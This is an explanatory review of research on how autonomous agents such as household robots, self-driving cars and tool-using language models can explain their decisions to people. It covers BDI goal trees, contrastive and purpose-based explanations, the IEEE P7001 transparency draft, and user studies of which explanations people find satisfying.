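# Explaining the decisions of autonomous AI agents to people: what makes an explanation comprehensible and what to leave out

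## What an autonomous agent's explanation is and who asks for one

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions over time to reach a goal. Examples include household robots, self-driving cars and language models that use tools to search the web, run code or send email. People who live or work with an agent sometimes want to know why it did what it did, and explaining its decisions means giving them an answer they can follow. Computer scientists, roboticists, philosophers and psychologists have studied what that answer should contain.

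*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) uses an invented kitchen scene to study when people want explanations. A user asks a robot to take the used cups off the table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer the table, so the user expects it to go there first. Instead it drives to the dishwasher and opens the door. The explanation is that the dishwasher was shut, and the robot can't open it while holding cups.

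An action is anything the agent does that changes the world or its own information about the world, such as opening a door or looking up a train time. An explanation is an answer to the question of why an action happened. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) takes that definition from philosophers and adds that the word also covers working out the causes and communicating them to someone else. The answer consists of explanatory factors, each a single goal, belief, preference or other cause. The robot's answer has two, the shut door and the full hands. It leaves out a third, the goal of getting the cups into the machine, because the user set that goal and hardly needs to hear it again.

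A reason can support an action without explaining why the agent chose it. Suppose the robot replied that opening the door first saves time. That might be true, and it might persuade the user that the robot behaved sensibly, but if time played no part in the choice, the robot has offered what Miller calls a justification. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced or accompanied the action.

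### Beliefs, goals, intentions and preferences

People usually explain one another's behaviour with a few mental terms, such as belief, goal, intention and preference, and much of the work on agents borrows them. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and a goal is a state they are trying to bring about. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with a boy who opens a window because he believes someone is outside and wants to see who it is. An intention is a goal or plan that someone has committed to and is acting on, as when a commuter has decided to take the 8:15 train and is already walking to the station. A preference ranks one option above another, as when someone would rather pay for good coffee than drink the free coffee at work.

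A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program with explicit beliefs and goals, and a record of the plans it has committed to. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a body of steps. When an event matches a plan's trigger and the agent's current beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent adopts that plan as an intention and starts on the steps. A step may itself be a plan, so one intention can contain another. In the kitchen example, the plan to store a used cup includes a smaller plan to open the dishwasher if necessary, which the agent adopts when it believes the door is shut.

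This design makes reasons easy to find because the program stores them as symbols that the explainer can look up. A "belief" here is a stored statement and doesn't imply an inner life. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues defend using human terms such as "belief". They argue that people perceive autonomous systems as working similarly to humans, so explanations might as well resemble the ones humans give for themselves. A language-model agent usually has no such list of beliefs and goals to consult, so its reasons are much harder to establish.

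### Explaining a prediction and explaining an agent

Most methods for explaining AI grew up around a different problem. A bank's model reads a loan application and returns a refusal, and the applicant wants to know which entries counted against them. Methods such as SHAP and LIME respond by giving each input feature a score for its influence on that one output. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, set out the difference formally. A predictor computes y = f(x), one output from one input. An agent produces a trajectory,

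τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it then observes.

An autonomous agent acts in many steps, so the cause that matters may come much earlier than the action being explained. An agent might book the wrong flight at step 30 because it misread a date at step 4. The agent also has a goal, and knowing it can make sense of an action that looks absurd by itself. For example, a robot told to put cups in the dishwasher may drive away from them because it needs to open the dishwasher first. Since the agent could have done something else, the explanation should cover why it took this action at that moment. The answer can depend on circumstances that change. If someone had left the dishwasher open that morning, the same robot with the same instruction would presumably have gone straight to the table. A method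 that scores the pixels in the robot's camera image may well rank the dishwasher handle highest, which would be correct but nearly useless to the person standing in the kitchen.

Chaduvula and colleagues tested how well older explanation methods work for agents. On an ordinary classification task, feature scores gave stable rankings (a rank correlation of 0.86). The researchers then collected runs of language-model agents on two benchmarks, airline customer service and web assistance. A language model read each trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and marked whether the agent had broken rules of good conduct, such as using tools correctly or keeping a consistent picture of the task. It did not know whether the run had succeeded. Using feature scoring, the researchers could identify which kinds of violation were associated with failure across all the runs,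 but they could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. For that, they had to read the trace. Failed runs were 2.7 times as likely to show an inconsistent picture of the task, which the researchers estimated was associated with a 49% drop in the chance of success.

That 49% is a correlation across runs, so fixing the inconsistency would not necessarily prevent the same share of failures. The experiment also concerns diagnosis by engineers, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary user would understand the result. Chaduvula and colleagues still think feature scores for a single step can be informative, provided the explainer also supplies the options the agent had, the state it was in, and some way of joining the steps into one account.

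### Explainable agency

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "explainable agency" for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They had in mind agents that receive instructions, act with little supervision, and then explain what they did. Their main example is a military robot that summarises its mission at a debriefing and then answers its human supervisor's questions. They thought this was much harder than explaining individual choices as they arise, roughly as a recommender system does when it tells a customer why it picked a film.

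An autonomous agent is expected to explain the choices it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected of each and why it chose as it did. It must also report what it did, in outline or in detail depending on the request, and explain how it adapted when events departed from the plan. On request, it must discuss what would have been better in hindsight or what it would have done in other circumstances. It must express all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise, whatever format the program uses internally.

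An agent can't explain its decisions from its final state alone. Langley and colleagues therefore require a way to represent choices and the criteria for them, an episodic memory that stores options and reasons at the time of the decision, and a way to retrieve the relevant part when someone asks a question. The memory is the most demanding requirement. If a designer logs only the actions, the rejected alternatives are lost, and skillful phrasing can't recover them. In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all these abilities.

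They assumed an agent that plans by searching through possible courses of action, so the rejected options exist and can be stored. This assumption fits language-model agents less well. Such an agent will write a paragraph about the options it weighed, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that this reasoning is the model's own report and can differ from what drove the behaviour. They want each stated intention shown next to the matching action and its result, so that people can see any discrepancy.

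### What people expect of an answer

Engineers have tended to judge explanations by their own standards. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed a reading list that researchers in the field had compiled for a workshop. Of the 17 papers on the topic, they found one whose method truly built on social-science research into how people explain. They acknowledge that this was a quick scan of a short list. They refer readers to Miller's longer survey of more than 250 publications for the findings of that research.

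According to Miller's summary, someone who asks why an event happened generally wants to know why it happened rather than something else they had in mind, called the foil. The kitchen user's foil is the robot going to the table first. The reply "because you asked me to load the cups" is true and faithful but doesn't help, since the request would explain a trip to the table just as well. The shut door does explain why the robot did what it did rather than going to the table first. Miller and colleagues give a similar example, in which saying that Mr. Jones opened a window because he was hot doesn't answer a listener's question about why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

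People also rarely want every cause of an event. They are content with one or two, which explainers choose by criteria such as how abnormal a cause was. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and "robots usually do this" doesn't tell the user why the robot did it. They also treat explanation as a kind of conversation, so a good explainer fits the answer to what it thinks the listener already believes.

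Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who dispute that every why-question implies a foil. They hold that some people ask out of curiosity how a fact fits into the world, and that these people want the unbroken chain of causes. The disagreement matters in practice because users seldom state the foil, and an agent that guesses wrongly will answer a different question from the one the user asked.

Miller also raises the possibility that, if the aim is to win someone's trust and get them to act well, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes work better than the true one. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems that would not accept such an explanation. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour and meaningful to the person receiving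 it, so a false explanation does not qualify even if it achieves those aims.

### From raw material to a finished answer

An explainer may be the agent itself or separate software that reads the agent's records. Either one must first gather its material. For a BDI agent, this is a log of past beliefs, goals and actions; for a language-model agent, it is its execution trace. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that raw traces are often too long and complex for non-technical readers. They therefore turn the trace into a structured report of each step, then write a short narrative from that report.

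The explainer then chooses what to include and how to word it. In *Ex-Plan*, a 2026 workshop paper on BDI agents, a user asks why a delivery robot took Route A when the user expected Route B. A satisfying answer refers to what the robot knew and was trying to do, and leaves out the counters and variables that would interest a programmer. The wording also determines the answer's specificity, or how concretely it names the facts of the case. "The dishwasher door was shut" is more specific than "something was in the way" but about as long.

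A full explanation of an agent's decision usually contains plenty that can be left out. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and fetches coffee. The full answer to why it got the card has six explanatory factors, which is a lot for such a simple task.

Delivery covers the form and timing of the answer. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, point to ChatGPT's agent mode, which displays each step as the model takes it. They argue that there are too many steps for users to review, so a display meant to support oversight may discourage it. They would rather let users choose what kind of explanation they get and when.

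Finally, somebody has to check what effect the explanations have. Langley and colleagues propose asking people how clear and suitable the answers were and how much they trust the agent, and also testing whether they can now predict what it will do. These measures can give different results. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations people rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped them.

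### Who asks, and what they want

A stakeholder is anyone with a reason to ask why the agent acted. Langley and colleagues mention a passenger whose car takes an unfamiliar turn, a player whose computer-controlled ally blocks the path, and a commander whose robot has dropped a high-priority goal. In the P7001 draft, Winfield and colleagues list five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. They leave out operators and developers, treating them as the people who apply the standard, but both have their own reasons to ask.

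| Who asks | What they want to know | What helps them |
|---|---|---|
| User | What it is doing, why, and what it would do if things changed | A short answer in plain language |
| Bystander | Whether this is a machine, and what it records about them | Clear identification and warnings |
| Operator | Whether it is still doing the job it was given | A summary, with answers to follow-up questions |
| Engineer | Which step went wrong | The trace and diagnostic tools |
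| Safety certifier | Whether the system works correctly and suits its purpose | Specifications and test evidence |
| Accident investigator | What led up to the event | A time-stamped log of inputs, decisions and reasons |
| Lawyer, expert witness or court | Who should answer for the outcome | The investigators' findings and the maker's own records |

The draft grades transparency separately for each group, on a scale from 0 to 5. For the user of a robot, level 1 is a manual, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?" For accident investigators, level 2 is a log of sensor readings, commands and movements, and level 4 adds the reasons for high-level decisions. A higher level is not always necessary. Winfield and colleagues imagine a firm designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals that leaves out the level 3 function,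 because the machine has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. A court needs more, and what it needs depends partly on legal duties to explain.

Ordinary users would ask about more than why an agent did something. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Of these, 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done, 12.6% were about its abilities, and 9.8% were why-questions. Only 28% of the why-questions explicitly named an alternative. Participants rated it most important that a robot could answer questions about how it would handle potential problems, at 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions ranked second from bottom, at 3.58.

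Those figures suggest that a why-button is not enough, though they probably understate the demand for reasons. The videos averaged 35 seconds and mostly showed robots working as expected, and people tend to ask why when something surprises them. People with little experience of robots asked what the robot had done in 23.3% of their questions, compared with 15.7% for more experienced people, who asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions.

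One explanation will not satisfy all these people. The P7001 drafters debated whether a plain log is enough or whether the system should put events in context, knowing that any context it supplies is its own interpretation and may introduce errors. A user can do little with a log, but an investigator has good reason to distrust a summary. Vineis and colleagues try to serve both from the same record. Their structured report ties each positive finding to an entry in the trace so that an investigator can check it, and the user gets the short narrative.

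## Why people explain behaviour by goals, and whether they do so for machines

The short narrative that a user gets will mostly be about goals and beliefs, since people explain one another's behaviour in those terms. The psychologist Bertram Malle described in detail how they do this, and programmers have since built his categories into software agents. Researchers have also used pictures of robots and videos of cars to test whether people want the same kind of explanation from a machine.

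### Reasons and mere causes

In Malle's account, the explanation people look for depends on whether they think the act was intentional. Suppose a guest's glass smashes on the floor. If people think he threw it, they want his reasons, meaning the beliefs, goals and preferences that led him to do it. If they think it slipped, they look only for a cause, such as wet hands, and it would be odd to ask what he was trying to achieve.

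Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* lists two further kinds of explanation in Malle's scheme. The first, the causal history of a reason, explains where the reason came from, as when a woman saves every penny because she grew up poor. The second, an enabling factor, explains how an act succeeded. For example, a burglar got in because someone had left a window open. Speakers also choose whether to mark a belief with a mental verb. "She took an umbrella because she thought it would rain" includes the verb. "She took an umbrella because it was going to rain" leaves it out, but the listener still understands that she expected rain.

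Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe also asked people what makes an act intentional. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) lists five components in their answers: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the act would lead to it, an intention to perform the act, the skill to perform it, and awareness of doing so. A beginner who hits the bullseye with his first dart wanted to hit it but has little skill, so people hesitate to say he did it intentionally.

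In a later paper, Knobe and Malle separate reasons from stable traits. "He left a big tip because he's generous" cites a trait, while "he wanted to thank the waiter" gives a reason. Psychologists had often asked only whether people explain behaviour by the person or by the situation, and both of these explanations count as explaining it by the person. The distinction also matters for machines, because "this car is cautious" describes how the car generally behaves, while "it slowed down to let the child cross" explains what it did just now.

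### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a reason why goals are so useful when he described three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of nature, for example to predict that a ball rolling towards the edge of a table will fall off. Someone who takes the design stance uses knowledge of how a thing was built to work. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* gives the example of an industrial machine, whose operator knows which button starts which operation. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

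Dennett's example was a chess computer. To predict its next move, a human opponent does best to assume that it is trying to win and to look for its best move. Nobody can predict the move from the physics of the computer's circuits, because there are too many variables. Reading the program would work in principle, but the best chess programs had become too complex even for their designers to predict that way.

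A purpose (or "teleological") explanation says what an action was for, while a mechanistic explanation cites the earlier events or conditions that produced the action. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the advantage of purpose explanations with a driver on the way home. If the usual road is closed, the driver takes another one and still gets home. Someone who knows the driver's goal can predict that outcome, but someone who knows only that the driver turned left because the light was green can't.

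However, an agent can pursue the same goal in different ways. Knowing that a car is going to the station doesn't help a cyclist predict whether it will brake at the next junction, and a mechanistic explanation may be more useful for that. Dennett's method also assumes that the agent acts rationally. Datteri (2026) points out that people may attribute mental states to a robot and still think it can act irrationally. Someone who thinks this couldn't use the robot's goal to predict what it will do.

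### Experiments with robots

Miller reports that Maartje de Graaf and Malle think people will expect human-style explanations from artificial agents. Thellman and colleagues tested part of this with 90 Swedish university students. Each student saw eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Ellis's behaviours included mopping the floor, baking a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was on a seven-point scale. They used the same scale to rate the plausibility of seven types of cause, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event and a disposition.

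The two groups gave very similar answers. Average ratings of intentionality were 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot, though students thought the person had somewhat more control (4.61 against 4.08). The researchers reported no significant difference in ratings of the causes in 46 of 58 comparisons, although seven causes for each of eight behaviours would give only 56.

Nine of the twelve differences concerned goals and dispositions. Students rated a goal as a more plausible cause when the robot burnt a cake than when the person did (2.3 against 1.4), and likewise when each broke a glass (2.5 against 1.6). These ratings are low, but they suggest a slight readiness to see a robot's mishaps as intended. In five of the eight cases, students found dispositions more plausible as causes of the person's behaviour than of the robot's. The researchers warn that the Swedish word they used for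 "disposition" can also mean a personality trait, which students may have been reluctant to attribute to a robot.

With fewer than 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small differences. The captions also contributed to the result by describing the robot in human terms, such as "lies about having cooked the dinner". The students then only had to rate causes that someone else had proposed.

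Explanations in people's own words avoid the second problem. de Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, analysed the wording of such explanations for signs that people were inferring mental states. Thellman and de Graaf cite the result as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans.

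Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, also collected free text, and varied how human the robot looked. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a Toyota machine with a single arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Each person wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each of ten chores, giving 1,800 explanations. The share that referred to mental capacities was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Most of the explanations that did so concerned what the robot knew, perceived or was trying to achieve. Only four mentioned a feeling, and two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

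Those percentages would be lower under a stricter coding rule. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as one to desire, though neither contains a word for a mental state. Still, the answers show that people expect a robot to give reasons and purposes more often than to cite its programming, instructions or sensors. People used machine language, such as a sensor being triggered, most often for the Toyota robot.

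Researchers disagree about how automatically people infer minds in machines. Thellman and de Graaf write that people can't help inferring a mind in other agents, including robots. Malle (2019), in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, argues that people do so selectively, in response to particular cues. The appearance results partly fit Malle's view, since a more human body raised the share. But the share was 64% even for a one-armed machine, and Kopecka and Such suggest that describing it as an autonomous robot that explains itself may have been a sufficient cue.

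### The driving study

Other experiments had given designers a reason to avoid explaining decisions by purposes. In one by Celar and Byrne, an algorithm judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied with a counterfactual explanation, which describes how things could have turned out differently ("if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit"), than with one that gave the 5 units the person had drunk as the cause. Gyevnar and colleagues suspected that this preference would not carry over to a self-driving car. An alcohol test applies a simple rule, whereas a car in traffic looks like an agent trying to get somewhere.

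They made 14 animated videos, each 5 to 15 seconds long, showing traffic from above, with one car coloured blue. In one, the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes hard when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, and a child follows the ball. Each of 54 people watched seven videos, learned where the blue car was going, and answered four prompts about it in their own words. One prompt asked only for a description of what the car did. The other three asked for an explanation of the car's purpose, a mechanistic explanation and a counterfactual one.

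A separate group of 382 people then rated the 986 explanations written for those three prompts. Each rater saw one video and 13 explanations of it, and each explanation got five to seven ratings. Raters scored how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was on five-point scales. These three scores were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality. Raters also judged whether the explanation helped them decide when to trust the car, and how much it referred to the car's goals, other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws.

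| Prompt | What it asked the writer for | Effect on rated quality | Effect on rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the car did this rather than something else to reach its goal | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Mechanistic | How the situation influenced the car | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the scene that would make the car act differently | Baseline | Baseline |

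The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Raters scored explanations from the purpose and mechanistic prompts about equally, and slightly higher than those from the counterfactual prompt. The effect on trust was even weaker. Effort doesn't seem to explain the difference in quality. Raters generally preferred longer explanations, but the counterfactual ones were the longest on average, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for length.

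The more an explanation seemed to raters to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated it, whichever prompt had produced it. When the researchers removed features from their statistical model one at a time, removing this perceived purpose worsened the fit more than removing road layout and traffic laws or removing other road users. The Akaike information criterion, on which a lower score is better, was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without road layout and traffic laws, and 14,108 without other road users. Perceived purpose was also the best predictor of rated trust.

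People mentioned purposes without being asked to. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases of purpose such as "in order to" or "to let". Of the rated explanations, 73% combined at least two kinds. A typical writer might say that the car saw the crossing and stopped so that the pedestrians could cross.

The wording of the prompts limits what follows from these results. The counterfactual prompt did not ask why the car had acted as it did, so it is not surprising that raters found the answers less satisfying as explanations. The purpose prompt asked why the car did one thing rather than another, which Miller thinks is the kind of question people usually have in mind. The experiment therefore gives no reason to stop answering such questions.

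The form of the counterfactual also matters. It can change the cause, as in "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped", or the action, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them". The second form makes the reason for stopping plain. Gyevnar and colleagues asked only for the first. They also didn't tell the raters where the car was going, although the people who wrote the explanations knew. Purpose explanations may therefore have scored well partly because they supplied that information.

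People wrote much the same explanations whether or not the car was described as self-driving. Half the writers read about a "self-driving car" and the other half about a "car". The label had no detectable effect on how good the explanations were (p = 0.44) or how much purpose the raters saw in them (p = 0.40). In a further analysis, the ratings were about fifty times as likely if the label made no difference as if it did. But the questions on which raters scored quality and trust all referred to a self-driving car, so the researchers did not test whether people judge an explanation differently when they think a human was driving.

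Gyevnar and colleagues measured ratings but did not test whether anyone understood the car better. They say it remains open whether purpose explanations help people predict what a car will do. The cars were animations, and they did not compare the explanations with the workings of a real driving system, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could have scored as well as a faithful one. All the participants were in the United States, and nearly all of them could drive. People may want different explanations of a system they know less about, such as one that routes network traffic.

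The researchers published the explanations and ratings as a dataset, Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD). The same group works on software that automatically explains driving decisions.

### Whether goal talk credits a machine with a mind

"The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" sounds as if the car has a mind. Gyevnar and colleagues worry that such wording encourages people to treat machines as human, with effects that are hard to predict. They add that a company could use such wording after an accident to draw attention away from the car's designers. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* cites earlier work in which people who attributed mental states to robots also accepted and trusted them more. The wording of an explanation alone could therefore make people trust a robot more, whether or not the robot deserves it.

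Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which some people overestimated a robot's abilities. They showed 155 people a video in which a man or woman distracts a Pepper robot and secretly moves a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen percent of the viewers attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the human was deceiving it. Robots arguably act on beliefs about objects around them and have no working grasp of what people think. The viewers who made this mistake were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. Nobody had given them an explanation in terms of goals, though, so the experiment doesn't show that such explanations cause the mistake.

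The usual reply is that describing machines in terms of goals is useful and needn't be literally true. People say that a laptop won't talk to the printer without believing that either machine has a mind. Thellman and colleagues give the example of a Donald Duck film, whose viewers understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks for stealing his pancakes but don't believe that he exists. In the same way, someone can use goals to predict what a robot will do without believing that it has an inner life. It is less clear how many people actually make this distinction. Datteri (2025) notes that few researchers have set out to study whether people believe robots really have minds, and that de Graaf and Malle's analysis didn't explicitly aim to settle the question.

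A designer can also keep the purpose and drop the mental verb. "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross" gives the purpose of the stop without mentioning wanting. This probably loses little, though Gyevnar and colleagues did not compare the two wordings. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) have built a platform that could be used to compare them. A simulated robot does the same thing each time, and a language model explains its behaviour in terms of mental states, purposes or mechanisms.

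Careful wording won't prevent every misunderstanding. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) criticises the idea that behaviour encodes a hidden inner state for the observer to decode. On this view, the robot's task ends once it has expressed the behaviour. A robot built that way wouldn't need to check how the listener had understood its explanation, and so couldn't correct someone who took "to avoid you" to mean that it knew what they were thinking.

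### When the machine does not have the goal

People can attribute the wrong goal to a machine even if they don't think it has a mind. Suppose a robot mower turns back at the edge of a flower bed, and a neighbour says it is protecting the flowers, when it is actually following a wire buried around the bed. The neighbour's explanation works every week until the owner moves the flowers to the other side of the wire and the mower cuts them down. Goals are useful explanations because they still predict the outcome when circumstances change, so the neighbour's explanation can't be defended as useful. People can test a supposed goal by changing something and seeing whether the machine still finds a way to reach it.

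For a BDI agent, the explainer can look up the goal. For many other agents, someone has to infer it from behaviour, and although algorithms exist for this, the result is a hypothesis. Sometimes the goal belongs to someone other than the agent. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a person whose loan application fails may fairly expect an explanation in terms of the bank's financial aims. This purpose explanation would be true as long as it attributed those aims to the bank and not to the model that scored the application.

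Under Malle's scheme, an explanation of an accident should give only its cause. If a robot drops a glass because its gripper slipped, any purpose it gave would be made up. Thellman and de Graaf therefore argue that a robot must be able to distinguish its intentional acts from accidents before it explains either. The Swedish students were slightly more inclined to see a goal behind a broken glass when a robot broke it than when a person did, so listeners may not notice if a robot gets this wrong.

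A goal can also be real but too general to help the person asking. Dennett's chess player does well to assume that the computer is trying to win. But if a programming error makes the computer throw away its queen, its programmer already knows that it was trying to win, and has to return to the design stance to find out what went wrong.

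## Building an explanation from an agent's goals, beliefs and preferences

To explain a particular action, an explainer needs the agent's general goal, the smaller goals that lead from it to the action, and the conditions under which the agent pursues each of them. A BDI agent's program contains these goals and conditions. In 2021, Winikoff and colleagues defined a function that turns them into reasons. It takes a question of the form "why did you do A?", a diagram of the agent's goals and a trace of its actions, and it returns a set of explanatory factors.

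### Goal trees

A goal tree is a diagram that breaks a goal into subgoals, alternatives and finally actions. The main goal is at the top, and each node below it is either another goal or an action. Actions have no nodes below them. Each action has pre-conditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and post-conditions, which hold afterwards. For instance, paying in a shop has the pre-condition that the agent has money, and going to the kitchen has the post-condition that the agent is in the kitchen.

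A goal has children, and its type determines what the agent does with them. The agent does all the children of an AND node, in any order. It does all the children of a SEQ node in a fixed order. It does just one child of an OR node, and each of those children has a condition that the agent must believe before it can choose that option. In simplified form, the definition in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* is:

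```
tree  = (action name, pre-conditions, post-conditions)
      | (goal name, type, one or more children)
child = (condition, tree)
```

The vertical bar means "or". Since each child contains a tree of its own, a goal tree can have any number of levels.

In Winikoff and colleagues' example, an academic called Jo is visiting another university and wants coffee. Jo stands in for the agent. The kitchen has a free machine that makes bad coffee and works only with a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes good coffee, and a shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee at a price. The tree looks like this:

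- Get coffee (OR)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (SEQ)
    - Get a staff card (OR)
      - Get own card, if Jo has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the kitchen machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (SEQ)
    - Go to the office
    - Get a pod
    - Get coffee from the office machine
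  - Get shop coffee, if Jo has money (SEQ)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee from the shop

The agent starts at the top node, "Get coffee". This is an OR node, so the agent checks the three conditions and selects an option whose condition it believes to be true, such as the kitchen. The kitchen option is a SEQ node, so the agent begins with its first step, getting a staff card. That step is another OR node, and here the agent chooses the action of getting its own card. It checks the action's pre-condition, performs the action and moves on to the next step. The finished trace has three steps: get own card, go to the kitchen, get coffee from the kitchen machine.

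A BDI agent's plans map directly onto such a tree, so the tree can be the agent's own program in another form. The goal that triggers a plan becomes an OR node, each plan for that goal becomes one of the node's options, and the steps in the plan's body become a SEQ node.

### How an agent comes to have preferences

The conditions may still leave an agent with several options. Programmers often settle the matter by the order in which they list the plans in a file. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, proposed that the agent should instead compare plans by their effects on what its user values. Their example is a care assistant that orders a meal for an elderly person. The programmer attaches numbers to each plan, so that choosing pizza, for instance, adds 20 to the satisfaction of the user's desires. The agent then looks for the plans that minimise

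Σ sal(v, g) · (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²,

summed over all the values v, such as health or wealth. T(v) is the target level for a value, S(v) is the level it would reach under the plan, and sal(v, g) is how much the value matters to the goal g. A value that has reached its target adds nothing to the sum. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Levels also fall over time, so a value that the agent has neglected becomes more pressing.

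When desire, health, wealth and sustainability are equally important, the assistant chooses a frozen meal. The meal raises desire and health by 10 each and sustainability by 15, but lowers wealth by 7. When wealth overrides everything else, the assistant chooses toast, which lowers wealth by only 1 but lowers health by 10.

Cranefield and colleagues argue that a few values can explain many decisions that would otherwise seem unrelated. Someone who cares about their health may still eat cake on their birthday, but walk to the shop to get it. Their 2017 model only chose plans, and they left explanation for later work. Winikoff and colleagues took up the idea by labelling each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance. They call the resulting preference a "valuing", Malle's term for a reason that expresses a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome.

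### Collecting the factors

The function first checks whether the action is in the trace. If it isn't, the question has a false premise, and the right answer is some form of "I didn't do that".

If the agent performed the action, the function moves up the tree from that action to the top and collects each goal along the way. These are the goals the agent was trying to achieve by performing the action.

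The function next adds the conditions that made the action possible, including the pre-conditions of the action itself and of the actions before it, because the agent couldn't have got that far without them. It ignores any branches of the tree that the agent had not yet entered, since they couldn't have affected the action.

The remaining factors come from the choices the agent made on its way down to the action. Suppose it reached an OR node with options N₁ to Nₙ, whose conditions are C₁ to Cₙ, and chose Nₓ. The function adds:

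- Cₓ, because the agent could not have chosen Nₓ without believing it
- "not Cᵢ" for each other option whose condition did not hold
- "I preferred Nₓ to Nᵢ" for each other option whose condition did hold

Each option the agent passed over therefore adds either a belief or a preference to the explanation. Suppose Jo goes to the shop for coffee while Ann is out. The office coffee adds the belief that Ann was not in her office, and the kitchen coffee adds Jo's preference for shop coffee over kitchen coffee. If Ann had been in, both options would have added preferences.

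These rules assume that the agent compared all its options. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* adds two types of node for choices made without that comparison. At the first type, the agent goes through the options in a fixed order and takes the first one whose condition holds. The failed conditions of the earlier options, not preferences, then explain the choice. At the second type, the conditions exclude one another, as when one plan is for an open door and another for a shut one. The condition of the chosen option already rules out the others, so the function adds nothing about them.

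### Why did you get your own staff card?

Suppose Jo follows the trace above, and someone asks, "Why did you get your own staff card?" At the time, a colleague could have lent Jo a card, Jo had money, and Ann was out. The unfiltered answer has eight factors.

| Factor | Kind | Where it comes from in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted to get a staff card | Goal | The node directly above the action |
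| I wanted to get kitchen coffee | Goal | The next node up |
| I wanted to get coffee | Goal | The top of the tree |
| I had my own card | Belief | The pre-condition of the action |
| A staff card was available | Belief | The condition on kitchen coffee |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | The failed condition on office coffee |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Preference | A colleague was available, so Jo could have borrowed a card |
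| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | Jo had money, so Jo could have gone to the shop |

"I had my own card" occurs twice in the tree, as the pre-condition of the action and as the condition on that option, but the function returns a set, so the belief counts only once. "Ann was not in her office" belongs in an answer about cards because her absence ruled out office coffee, which doesn't require a card.

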